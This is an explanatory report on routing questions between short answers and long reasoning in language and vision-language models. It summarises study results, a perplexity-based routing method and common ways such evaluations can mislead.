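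Prompting a model to mark where each object is before it answers can improve accuracy when the picture conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. In tests by Ding and colleagues, this raised Qwen's accuracy on edited pictures, such as a pig with an extra leg, from 8.1% to 29.8%. The accuracy of InternVL, which rarely marked the right number of objects, fell from 10.5% to 7.2%. The method also makes a model rely on its marks when they are wrong. Whenever Qwen marked an object that had been removed from a photograph, it then answered that the object was there.

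### Adaptive routing

A router gives each question either a short answer or long reasoning. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonged Reasoning Is Not All You Need*, let the model write a short answer first and measured its perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.18. If the second probability is 0.3, the perplexity is 1.92. The researchers fitted one bell curve to the perplexities of right answers in the training data and another to those of wrong answers. If a new answer's perplexity fits the second curve better, the model reasons at length and answers again.

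The table compares each trained model with itself in three modes, with average output tokens in brackets:

| Questions | Model | Always short | Always long | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, charts and forms | Qwen2-VL-7B | 75.8% (12) | 72.3% (430) | 77.9% (87) |
| Mathematics and common sense | Qwen2.5-7B | 55.8% (9) | 78.8% (115) | 81.1% (69) |
| Mathematics and common sense | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% (9) | 76.0% (145) | 74.9% (93) |

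Routing beat both fixed modes in two of the three cases and used far fewer tokens than long reasoning in all three. The long mode may have been unusually weak on images, because the model learned it from traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after being given the right answer and the text of each document, but not the image.

Results from 2026 show reductions in reasoning more clearly than gains in accuracy. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the model's first token after the opening of its reasoning section to decide whether it should reason. On 500 mathematics problems, a small R1 model that always reasoned got 83.6% right. Sending 62 of the problems to the short mode gave 83.8%, or one more right answer. A slightly lower threshold sent 155 to the short mode and gave 82.2%, or seven fewer right answers than always reasoning. The threshold therefore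 needs careful tuning, and the model may be able to skip reasoning safely on only a few questions. In *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), a small Qwen reasoning model could answer about a third of 1,000 sampled image questions directly.

For image tasks, a router can also choose between longer reasoning and a more detailed view of the image. Ding and colleagues added image tokens when a model failed to locate the relevant object and added reasoning when it failed the same problem in text form. On MathVerse, this gave Qwen 72.0% with about 4,900 tokens per question, compared with 75.0% and 9,500 tokens for the best uniform setting. Spending the same computation on random questions gave 63.7%, so diagnosing the failures helped. But the rule used the answer key to decide what had failed, and the token counts exclude the extra checks. A deployed router would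 have to predict the failures and would probably do worse.

*Addressing Overthinking in Large Vision-Language Models via Gated Perception-Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes a trained controller that makes a similar choice while the model is writing. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) trains a model to pick among three reasoning modes, because too much reasoning added hallucinated steps to perceptual tasks and too little led it to misread ambiguous ones. Both papers report good accuracy with shorter responses.

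Routing by uncertainty has a particular weakness on factual questions. It sends the questions the model is least sure of to long reasoning, and many of those will concern facts the model never learned. Longer reasoning is most likely to replace an abstention with a guess on these questions. A confident false answer also never triggers a second attempt. Lu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues measured accuracy without counting abstentions, so their results can't show how serious this weakness is. A router for factual questions probably also needs the options to search and to decline.

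### How such a test can mislead

The easiest mistake is to count only accuracy, which would have favoured long reasoning in the invented comparison however much harm a wrong answer would do. Zhao, Hooi and Ng therefore recommend publishing accuracy, hallucination and abstention rates together.

Comparing different models can also mislead. On BEAF, InternVL did slightly better with reasoning than without, but its 76.3% with reasoning was still below Qwen's 84.1% without it. Comparing only those two scores would wrongly suggest that reasoning caused the gap. The same problem arises when a provider updates a model between two runs, so the test needs repeating after an update.

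A setting labeled "long" can produce very different amounts of reasoning on different tasks. Lu and colleagues trained models to give only long answers, and these averaged 72 tokens on one set of common-sense questions and 978 on a set of chart questions. The second average is so close to the 1,024-token limit that the limit must have cut many of those traces short. Plotting results by the label "long" would treat both as the same amount of reasoning.

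Measured lengths can also mislead when they are used to sort answers within a single setting. In *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, traces averaged 201 tokens for correct answers and 242 for answers with perception failures. The medians were much closer, at 198 and 216, so a minority of very long traces probably accounts for much of the gap. Those traces may be about the pictures that were hardest to make out.
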